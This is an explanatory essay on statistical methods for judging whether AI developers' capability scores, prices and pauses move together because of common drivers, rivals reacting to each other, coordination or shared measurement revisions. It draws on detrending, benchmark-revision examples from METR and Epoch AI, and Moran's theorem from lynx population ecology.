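# Telling common external drivers from coordination when AI developers' indicators move together

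## Why indicators of different AI developers move together

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and SpaceXAI makes Grok. Meta and Chinese firms such as Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance compete with them. Outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies, so they track indicators such as test scores, prices, launch dates and announced pauses. The indicators of rival developers often move together. Scores climb at several companies in the same months, and one company's price cut follows another's within hours. In September 2026, the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

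Indicators of different AI developers can move together for quite different reasons, and the problem of telling such causes apart is older than AI. Ecologists faced it with animal populations that rise and fall in the same years despite being hundreds of kilometres apart. Economists faced it with countries whose output rises and falls together, and competition authorities with rival firms that raise their prices on the same day. Most of the statistical tests that suit AI developers come from these three fields.

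### What the indicators measure

A capability index condenses a model's results on many tests into one number. The best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The rule that links scores to the index stands in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and the expected score is

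$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using results from all developers' models, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. One developer's capability estimate therefore depends partly on how other developers' models did on the same tests.

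The task time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works unattended. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

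A price is what a developer charges for using a model, normally per million tokens (fragments of words). A release date is the day customers first get access. A pause is an announced halt or delay in training or release. For example, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. Release dates and pauses are events rather than continuous series, so they need their own tests.

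### Four explanations

A **common driver** is an outside cause that acts on several developers at once. The shortage of memory chips is a current example. In October 2025, Reuters (2025) reported from people briefed on the talks, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked the chip maker Micron for as much memory as it could deliver at any price, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to lobby Samsung and SK Hynix for supply. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory as the current bottleneck in March. A shortage like this could slow American and Chinese developers in the same quarter even if none of them knew what the others were doing. It need not slow them equally, because developers differ in their exposure, which is how strongly they respond to the driver. A company with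 a long supply contract is less exposed than one that buys month by month.

**Parallel conduct** is similar behaviour by rivals who watch and react to one another without any agreement. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the prices of some of its AI services by up to 97%, and within hours Baidu made services built on its Ernie models free, according to The Star's *Alibaba sparks China AI price war with spate of steep discounts* (2024). ByteDance had announced very low prices the week before. Baidu did not need to contact Alibaba to react this way, because Alibaba's prices were public and customers could switch.

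**Coordination** also produces similar behaviour, but through communication and a shared commitment, which may be entirely open. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord on AI with the US administration. In Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House says the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If several of these companies announce auditors in the last week of December, the accord will be a documented cause of the cluster.

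Secret or tacit commitments are harder to establish, and they matter legally. In September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued four developers over an alleged deal to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing its own work for safety. A chart of capability scores could look the same in either case.

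**Shared measurement** is the easiest of the four explanations to forget. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). Someone comparing METR's chart from February with one from late March would have seen the time horizons of several developers' newest models fall together, although the models had not changed.

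Actual episodes seldom have a single explanation. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an economist at the payments company Ramp who calls this a price war, which would make it parallel conduct. But both developers attributed the lower prices to efficiency gains. If those gains came from engineering methods known throughout the industry, the methods were a common driver. Chinese competition is another possible common driver. In August, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) had already attributed two pricing decisions to it: OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80%, and Anthropic dropped a planned increase on another. Each of these explanations may account for part of the price change in September.

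How quickly an indicator can respond helps to explain why it moved. A company can change a price or bring forward a launch in a day, but training a model takes longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, shortly after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red" and move staff and computing power to ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had determined the week of the launch. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that outside customers had tested the model for several weeks, which would put its completion before the code red. The testing is decent evidence that Google's release did not cause GPT-5.2 to exist, but weak evidence about why OpenAI chose that launch date. The evidence on the date is mainly the word of Simo, who had a reason to play down the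 rivalry.

### One model for all four

Correlation is the usual starting point. It is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two series move together. At 1, every above-average change in the first series comes with a proportionate above-average change in the second; at 0, a straight line through the data gives no help in predicting one from the other. Correlation has no direction and names no cause. To get at causes one has to write down how the changes might arise, and a single equation is enough for most purposes:

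$$x_{i,t} = a_i + b_i F_t + \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\, x_{j,t} + e_{i,t}$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the change in developer *i*'s indicator during period *t*, such as the points it gained on a capability index in one quarter. The first term, $a_i$, is the developer's own trend. $F_t$ is the common driver in that period, and $b_i$ is the developer's exposure to it. The coupling coefficient $c_{ij}$ is how much of developer *j*'s change carries over to developer *i*. The last term, $e_{i,t}$, is the developer's own noise, from events such as a failed training run, a lucky idea or the departure of a good team.

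In a constructed example, a developer's own trend is 3 points a quarter. A chip shortage has the value −4 and the developer's exposure to it is 0.5, which subtracts 2 points. Its only rival gains 4 points, and with a coupling of 0.25 this adds 1 point, perhaps because the developer's managers respond to the rival's progress by adding computing power. Noise adds half a point. The developer therefore gains 3 − 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 points.

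The term $b_i F_t$ represents common drivers. The coupling term covers any influence of one developer's conduct on another's, with or without an agreement, so it includes both parallel conduct and coordination, and the equation alone cannot separate them. An agreement with a fixed date affects all its parties at once, so in the data it may look more like a common driver than a chain of reactions. Shared measurement has no term because the equation describes what developers do, and a faulty measure changes only what observers record. In recorded data, it usually looks like a common driver to which every developer is exposed. For simplicity, the equation assumes that rivals react within the same period. Where reactions take longer, the previous period's $x_{j,t-1}$ replaces $x_{j,t}$.

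An analyst who has measured a driver, such as deliveries of memory chips, can estimate its effect and subtract it together with the trend, leaving the residual. If the residuals of two developers still rise and fall together, the analyst needs to judge whether the remaining correlation is more than luck. This requires a null model, a description of what the data would look like without the effect under test. For coupling, the natural null model sets every $c_{ij}$ to zero and keeps the rest. The analyst then estimates how often this model would produce a correlation at least as large as the observed one. If it rarely would, that is evidence against the null model as a whole, but it doesn't establish that the developers are coupled. The model may have left out a second driver, such as a new training method that everyone adopted that year, which could produce the correlation without any developer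 influencing another.

More data would not necessarily tell two explanations apart. Whether unlimited data could do so, under stated assumptions, is the question of identification. A constructed example with two developers, A and B, shows how the answer can be no. The example uses only how far each developer's quarterly gain lies from its own trend. All the random parts below have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and are independent of one another and from quarter to quarter.

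- *Common driver.* Each developer's deviation is the driver plus its own noise. The driver has variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean) and each noise term has variance 1. Each deviation then has variance 2. The covariance, which is the part of the variation that they share, is 1, and the correlation is 1/2 = 0.5.
- *Coupling.* There is no driver. A's deviation is pure noise with variance 2. B watches A, and B's deviation is half of A's plus noise with variance 1.5. B's variance is 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the correlation is again 0.5.

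The two cases produce data with the same distribution, not just the same correlation, because averages, variances and covariance fully determine the distribution of a pair of normally distributed series of this kind. An analyst with a thousand years of quarterly scores could therefore tell the cases apart no better than one with ten years.

Coupling and a common driver would have different effects if A stopped work for a reason entirely its own and fell 4 points below trend. B should then fall 2 points below its trend, on average, under coupling, but carry on as before under a common driver. Observing such a stop would distinguish the two cases, but stops with causes confined to one developer are scarce. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, for example, describes Anthropic's delay alongside months of incidents at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic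 itself, any of which might have affected all developers at once. Without an isolated stop, the analyst needs evidence from outside the two series: a direct measurement of the driver, a developer with no exposure to it, a pair of developers with no contact, or the order in which things happened. Each of these relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

### What forecasters have at stake

Suppose five developers all show rapid growth and a forecaster wants the underlying rate. Five agreeing measurements look like strong evidence, and they would be if they were independent. If every pair of developers has the same correlation ρ, the average of *n* of them is only as precise as the average of

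$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The reason is that independent noise partly cancels in an average, whereas a movement that all developers share survives the averaging intact. The constructed figures below assume that each developer's growth in a quarter scatters around the underlying rate with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2 index points.

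| Correlation between developers | Independent developers that five are worth | Standard error of the five-developer average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.55 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.83 |

Adding developers provides little extra evidence. If the correlation between developers is 0.5, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than two independent ones. Adding quarters does help if the driver takes a new value each quarter, but some drivers appear once and persist. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and that the best description was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On those three measures, the trend for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep as the trend for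 other models. If the new reasoning methods caused the speed-up, five developers that accelerated after 2024 are closer to one observation of the methods' effect than to five. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the possibility that the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizons is a measurement artefact common to the two.

The arithmetic in the table is the same whatever caused the correlation, but the forecast depends on the cause. Suppose five developers all slow from 4 index points a quarter to 2. If a memory shortage is responsible, the forecaster should study chip factories, and growth will probably recover over several quarters as new production lines open. If four developers are following a leader, the leader's plans matter most. If the benchmarks have run out of hard questions, capability may not have slowed at all.

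An agreement is the difficult case for a forecaster, because the developers could still go faster but are choosing not to. In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement, quoted by Huamani, that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Under that pressure, one developer leaving the agreement could be enough to make the rest stop holding back. Growth could then return to 4 points within a quarter, or exceed that for a while if developers release work they had held back. A forecaster who had taken the slow quarters for a new trend would have seen the same slowdown at five developers and had no warning of the rebound.

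## Preparing the data: trends, release dates and shared yardsticks

Capability scores at almost every developer rise over time, and two series that both rise are highly correlated. The correlation between OpenAI's and Google's raw scores, for example, would be close to 1 even if the two companies had never reacted to each other. An analyst has to remove the trend before treating the remaining movement as evidence, and every method of removing it also discards useful information.

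### Why unrelated scores correlate

Let two developers' scores, *A* and *B*, both grow by *b* points a year, with some noise around the trend:

$$A_t = a_1 + bt + u_t, \qquad B_t = a_2 + bt + w_t$$

The noise terms *u* and *w* each have variance σ² and are independent of each other and of time. The two series then have only the passage of time in common, so their covariance is *b*²Var(*t*), where Var(*t*) is the variance of the observation dates. Each series has variance *b*²Var(*t*) + σ². The correlation is the covariance divided by this variance:

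$$r = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t)+\sigma^2}$$

A constructed example has growth of 15 index points a year, a window of 2.5 years and noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Evenly spaced dates over *T* years have a variance of about *T*²/12, which is 0.52 here. The numerator is 225 × 0.52 = 117. Adding the noise variance of 9 gives a denominator of 126, so the correlation is 0.93. The growth rate is realistic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI, and its estimate of growth among the best models works out at 13 to 16 ECI points a year, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale.

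If the developers really do affect each other, or a common driver disturbs both, their noise terms have a correlation ρ of their own, which adds ρσ² to the numerator. The effect on the total is tiny:

| Length of window (constructed example) | Correlation of raw scores, unrelated noise | Correlation of raw scores, noise correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 2.5 years | 0.93 | 0.96 |
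| 5 years | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Ten quarterly scores are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.93 from one of 0.96. A longer window makes this harder, because the trend accounts for a growing share of the variance.

Yule (1926) named the problem in *Why do we sometimes get nonsense-correlations between time-series?*. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate in England and Wales and the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England both fell, with a correlation of 0.95. Yule also showed that such correlations can arise without a steady trend. In a random walk, each period's random change permanently shifts the level, so the series wanders, and short stretches of two unrelated random walks often have large correlations, positive or negative. AI capability probably behaves somewhat like this, since a developer that finds a better training method keeps it for all its later models.

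### Detrending and differencing

Detrending fits a line to each developer's scores and keeps each score's distance from the line. Differencing replaces each score with its change from the previous score. In the constructed example, either method lowers the expected correlation between the unrelated developers from 0.93 to 0.

Whether to detrend or difference depends on the noise. Detrending is better if the noise is temporary, like an unlucky test run, because the residuals keep their standard deviation of 3 points, whereas each quarterly change contains two noise terms and has a standard deviation of 4.2. If random changes accumulate, differencing is better because subtracting a fitted line leaves the accumulated fluctuations in the data. Capability scores probably contain both kinds of noise, so it's sensible to use both methods and to distrust a result that appears under only one.

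A straight line also fits poorly when the trend bends. In another constructed case, two developers' indicators both grow by 8 points a year for two and a half years, then by 16 points a year for the next two and a half. Their noise is unrelated, again with a standard deviation of 3. Straight lines fitted to the five years leave the same V-shaped pattern in both sets of residuals, and this single shared change in growth rate produces the entire detrended correlation of about 0.48. The correlation of quarterly changes is only about 0.05, because the bend just raises the average quarterly change from 2 points to 4.

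Differencing can also mislead. Suppose B follows A one quarter later, with half of A's temporary noise carrying over. The same-quarter correlation of their changes is then −0.25, so B appears to do the opposite of A. This happens because A's noise has usually faded by the time B's score reflects it. Comparing A's changes with B's changes one quarter later would reveal the true relation, but only an analyst who suspected a delay would make that comparison.

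Slow changes are also hard to see in quarterly differences. If growth halves from 15 points a year to 7.5, each quarterly gain shrinks by 1.9 points, which is less than half the standard deviation of a quarterly change. But after a year the score is 7.5 points below its old trend, which is 2.5 times the noise in a single score. Detrended scores therefore show the slowdown better, provided the analyst fits the trend line to the earlier period and extends it. A line fitted to the whole window includes the slow quarters, so it understates the slowdown. If developers had been holding back under an agreement since the first observation, their restraint would be part of the trend, and neither differencing nor detrending could reveal it.

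Even clean data would include few observations. With ten quarterly scores per developer and a linear trend removed from each series, the correlation between two unrelated developers' scores exceeds about 0.67 in absolute value 5% of the time. This 5% threshold is higher after differencing if the noise is temporary, because consecutive changes share a noise term. At these thresholds, a true correlation of 0.5 between one pair of developers would usually go undetected.

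### Release dates and selective reporting

Those calculations assume a new score every quarter. A developer's capability may change every week, but outsiders see a new score only when it releases a model. Analysts usually fill the gaps by carrying the last score forward until the next release, which makes the timing of releases look like changes in capability. Suppose two developers each improve by a steady 3.75 points a quarter (constructed figures). If both release models in the first and third quarters, each has recorded gains of 7.5, 0, 7.5 and 0, and the correlation between them is 1. If one releases in the second and fourth quarters instead, the correlation is −1. Dividing each gain by the time since that developer's previous release gives 15 points a year throughout and removes the artefact. Whether release dates cluster more than expected by chance has to be tested separately, on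 the dates themselves.

Analysts must also date each result by the model's release. METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its chart on 3 February 2026 and GPT-5.2 on 4 February, though both models were released in 2025. An analyst who used METR's publication dates would see Google and OpenAI advance a day apart. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, often publishes later than that, and doesn't promise to cover every model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

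Developers also decide which models the public sees. METR, whose staff had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports three recent unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July. The commentator thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could have been read as showing one jump and an otherwise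 unchanged rate of progress.

The two estimates overlap, and outsiders can't check the higher one, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even so, the existence of the unreleased models makes public scores poor evidence about a pause. A developer whose best public score stays flat for four months may have stopped training, or it may have a better model that it is still testing or keeping for its own engineers.

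The same delay can also distort the apparent order of events. If two developers stop training on the same day, and one normally needs four months from the end of training to a release while the other needs eight, the effect will appear in their public scores four months apart, and the slower developer will seem to have followed the other. Announcements and the dates of training runs, where developers disclose them, are better evidence of when each developer acted.

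Developers also differ in what they report about a released model. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compiled results for 34 models from 10 developers and notes that most came from the developers themselves, with independent checks following weeks or months later. Scores also depend heavily on how much computing power a model uses per answer. When GPT-5.4 used more, its score on a science test rose by 7.8 percentage points relative to what its score on a coding test would predict. For the ECI, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across such settings, so a model tested only at a low-compute setting will look worse than one tested at every setting. If several developers begin to publish high-compute results around the same time, their scores will rise together without any change in how they train.

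Tables that list only record-breaking models add a further bias. A model enters such a table by beating every rival's previous best, so its recorded score depends on theirs. Suppose developers A and B release five models in this order: A scores 144, B 142, B 147, A 146 and A 150. The record table contains only 144, 147 and 150, so A and B appear to alternate in steps of 3 points. More entrants also raise the record by luck alone. If every developer has the same true capability and each score has a noise of 3 points, the best of two scores is on average 1.7 points above the truth, and the best of five is 3.5 points above it. Records are reasonable for tracking the best available capability, which is how Ho and colleagues use them. To compare developers, the analyst needs all releases, including those that set no record.

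### When the yardstick moves

METR published the mechanism behind its correction of March 2026, which explains why the horizons of recent models fell more than those of older ones. To obtain a time horizon, METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times and fits a curve to its successes:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's old fitting procedure mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every curve too flat. Strong models solve most of the tasks, so their 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Their horizons therefore came out too long, while those of weak models tended to come out too short.

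The correction therefore looked like a common driver that affected the strongest models most. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress if horizons double every 131 days.

A model's horizon can even fall when its performance improves. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Other choices mainly affect one developer. Excluding tasks with public content cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but generally changed other models' horizons by only 5 to 10%.

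The set of tasks matters as much as the formula. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31; the others rest on estimates. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, and progress looked faster although no model had changed.

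Two independent reanalyses help to show which comparisons are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring for growth rates, although the author could not test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Developers that passed through this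 easier range in the same period would all have seemed to speed up, then slow down as they left it.

Benchmark ceilings also cause shared slowdowns. With an illustrative slope of 0.1 in the ECI formula, a gain of 10 capability points raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark of matching difficulty. If a model already scores 88%, the same gain adds only 7 percentage points. In Amin's data, the scores of the five best coding models span 1.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but 9.1 points on the science test GPQA Diamond. Similar coding scores at the top are therefore weak evidence that developers are keeping pace with each other.

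Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but they become very uncertain near the upper end of the task suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A METR progress report (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", and METR now marks values above 16 hours as unreliable. On 20 November 2026, METR published a revised assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons from spring 2026 and from the new assessment are therefore measured with different yardsticks.

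METR fits each model separately, so a new model from OpenAI cannot alter the horizon of an existing model from Google. A new model can alter existing models' scores in the ECI, because Ho and colleagues use a joint fit that keeps the squared gaps between predicted and actual benchmark scores small across all models. The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does dividing them all by some number and multiplying the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues therefore give one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses its two anchor models instead, and Epoch AI's rough plan in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* was to keep them at 130 and 150 as new benchmarks came in.

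When an index is anchored to two models, revising the estimate for one of them can make other developers' scores move together. In a constructed example, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and their capabilities on the underlying scale are 1.8 and 2.6, so a gap of 0.8 corresponds to 20 index points. A newer Google model at 3.0 then gets 160 points, and an Anthropic model at 2.9 gets 157.5. If new benchmarks lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.5 and leave the others unchanged, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, while the Google and Anthropic models each rise by about 4 points.

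The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) now includes 59 benchmarks and 264 models, up from 38 and 179 in the paper. Scores for 14 of the benchmarks come from developers. The index also uses METR's time horizons as an input, so a revision by METR can change the ECI, and the two measures are less independent than they look.

Correcting a benchmark can change the measured gap between models, as it did with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI gives error rates of 43% for the first three tiers of the original version and 40% for the hardest tier, and rescales the old scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. On the hardest tier, an old score of 6% becomes 10%, and 54% becomes 90%. If the slope in the index formula stays the same, this widens the capability gap between two such models by half. The full effect on the index is smaller, since other benchmarks also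 count and the joint fit can change the slope. Where a model has results on both the old and the corrected version, only the corrected one enters the index, so the positions of older and newer models may be based on different sets of problems.

Analysts can guard against revisions by recording the data's vintage, the state of the whole table on a particular day, as economists do with national accounts. All developers' scores should come from one vintage. The analyst can then repeat the calculation for the same models on a later vintage, and any change in the correlation must come from the measurement. Subtracting the average movement of all developers removes a revision only if it affected them all equally. When the effects are unequal, as they were with METR's correction, the analyst needs to estimate a common factor instead.

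### Correlation across benchmarks

Some published correlations compare tests, though they can sound like comparisons of rival developers. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common between each pair. It used rank correlation, which compares the order of the models rather than the size of the gaps between them. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same domain, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different domains. One sentence on Epoch's web page swaps these figures, but Epoch's newsletter confirms that the higher one is for pairs in the same domain.

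Each observation in this analysis is a model, and models that do well at mathematics tend to do well at coding. That supports using a single capability index, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google improve in the same quarter. In a hypothetical case, every model from two developers scores the same in mathematics as in coding, but each developer improves only in years when the other doesn't. The correlation across benchmarks is then 1, while the correlation between the developers' yearly gains is −1.

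Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates also tends to inflate correlations between benchmarks, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

Amin reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, across 34 models from 10 developers. Amin calls this "population coupling", but it does not measure one developer's influence on another. The correlation drops to 0.65 in the 23 models with the best-documented scores. Within single developers that have at least four models, it exceeds 0.87, which Amin attributes to each developer's way of training. A trend over time would produce much the same number, since a developer's successive models usually improve on both tests.

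To measure co-movement between developers, one would fix the benchmark, compute each developer's gains over matching periods and correlate the gains. Amin's collection has nine models from Anthropic and five each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Five models yield four gains, and with four pairs of gains, two unrelated developers would show a correlation above 0.95 or below -0.95 about one time in twenty.

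## The spatial test from ecology: shared weather or movement between populations

Two developers' scores may still rise and fall together after an analyst removes trends and measurement revisions from the data. Ecologists faced the same puzzle with the Canada lynx. Fur-trade records show that lynx numbers rose and crashed about every ten years, and *Structures and patterns of population processes* reports that these cycles were closely synchronized across all regions of Canada.

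One possible explanation is the weather, if good and bad years reached distant regions together. Another is movement, because lynx that leave crowded regions for emptier ones even out the numbers. In the terms used for AI developers, weather is a common driver and movement is a form of coupling. Liebhold, Koenig and Bjørnstad (2004), in *Spatial Synchrony in Population Dynamics*, add a third cause, predators or prey that are themselves mobile or synchronised, and warn that all three can produce nearly identical patterns in the data.

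### Moran's theorem

The Australian statistician Patrick Moran showed that weather could synchronise populations without any movement. Moran (1953), in *The Statistical Analysis of the Canadian Lynx Cycle*, started from a model of the lynx catch in the Mackenzie River district. Let $x_t$ be the logarithm of the catch in year *t*, minus its long-run average. Then

$$x_t = 1.4101\,x_{t-1} - 0.7734\,x_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

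The shock $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of each year's catch that the previous two years' catches do not predict. The two coefficients produce cycles about ten years long that shrink by about 12% a year, so the cycles would die out without new shocks.

The theorem is easier to derive with one past year instead of two. Take two populations with no movement between them:

$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

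The persistence *a* is the share of a deviation that is left a year later. The shocks ε and η have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ within each year, and shocks from different years are independent. Substituting each equation into itself again and again turns the deviations into weighted sums of past shocks:

$$x_t = \varepsilon_t + a\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + a^2\varepsilon_{t-2} + \dots, \qquad y_t = \eta_t + a\,\eta_{t-1} + a^2\eta_{t-2} + \dots$$

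The variance of each population is σ²(1 + *a*² + *a*⁴ + …), which adds up to σ²/(1 − *a*²). The covariance is the same sum multiplied by ρ, because only shocks from the same year are related. The correlation between the populations is therefore

$$r = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2/(1-a^2)}{\sigma^2/(1-a^2)} = \rho$$

By Moran's theorem, if two populations have identical linear dynamics and no movement between them, the correlation between them equals the correlation between their environments. Persistence cancels out of the correlation because it is the same in both populations. In Moran's two-year model, the weights on past shocks are more complicated, but they are also the same for both populations, so they cancel too.

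The cycles and their synchrony can therefore have separate causes, as *Structures and patterns of population processes* emphasises. Lynx numbers could cycle because lynx and their prey, the snowshoe hare, affect each other's numbers, while the weather only keeps the cycles in different regions aligned.

Moran then compared the Mackenzie shocks with temperatures at three weather stations. The highest correlation, 0.394 over 48 winters, was with the temperature of the coldest winter month at Edmonton two trapping seasons earlier. Winter temperatures at Edmonton and Winnipeg had a correlation of 0.681. If lynx near Winnipeg responded to local winter temperatures as strongly as the Mackenzie lynx did to Edmonton's, this one variable would give the two sets of shocks a correlation of only 0.394 × 0.681 × 0.394 = 0.11. Moran accepted that his temperature series were too weak to explain the synchrony,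 but thought that all the weather factors together might explain it.

He also considered whether the weather had affected the trappers rather than the lynx, which would be a case of shared measurement. Heavy snow, for instance, might have kept trappers at home. Catches would then have been higher in milder winters, but their correlation with the same winter's temperature was slightly negative at all three stations. He was still troubled that other animals, including fish, cycled in unison with the lynx, and that rabbits on Anticosti Island, where no lynx lived, reportedly cycled in step with those on the mainland.

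### What movement adds

Suppose now that animals move. Each year a fraction *m* of each population's deviation passes to the other population, and then the year's shocks arrive:

$$x_t = a\,[(1-m)\,x_{t-1} + m\,y_{t-1}] + \varepsilon_t$$
$$y_t = a\,[(1-m)\,y_{t-1} + m\,x_{t-1}] + \eta_t$$

The two equations are tangled together, but their sum and their difference are not. Movement leaves the total unchanged, so the sum *s* = *x* + *y* behaves as if nobody had moved. The difference *d* = *x* − *y* shrinks from both sides, because the higher population loses what the lower one gains:

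$$s_t = a\,s_{t-1} + (\varepsilon_t + \eta_t), \qquad d_t = a(1-2m)\,d_{t-1} + (\varepsilon_t - \eta_t)$$

Each is now a simple series with its own persistence, so the earlier formula gives their variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{1-a^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{1-a^2(1-2m)^2}$$

The variance of the sum minus the variance of the difference is four times the covariance of *x* and *y*, and the two variances added together are four times the variance of either population. Hence

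$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)-\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(d)}$$

In a constructed example, the persistence is 0.8, the movement is 0.1, the shock correlation is 0.3 and the shock variance is 1. The sum of the two populations has a variance of 2.6/0.36 = 7.22. Their difference has a persistence of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a variance of 1.4/0.59 = 2.37. The correlation between the populations is the gap between these two variances divided by their total, which is 4.85/9.59, or about 0.51.

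By Moran's theorem, two populations without movement would reach the same correlation if their shocks had a correlation of 0.51. If these shocks also had a slightly smaller variance, 0.86, no set of counts from a single date could distinguish the two cases. The difference appears only from one year to the next:

| Constructed example | No movement, shock correlation 0.51 | Movement 0.1, shock correlation 0.30 |
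|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the populations in the same year | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Persistence of the sum | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Persistence of the difference | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Correlation of a population with itself a year earlier | 0.80 | 0.76 |
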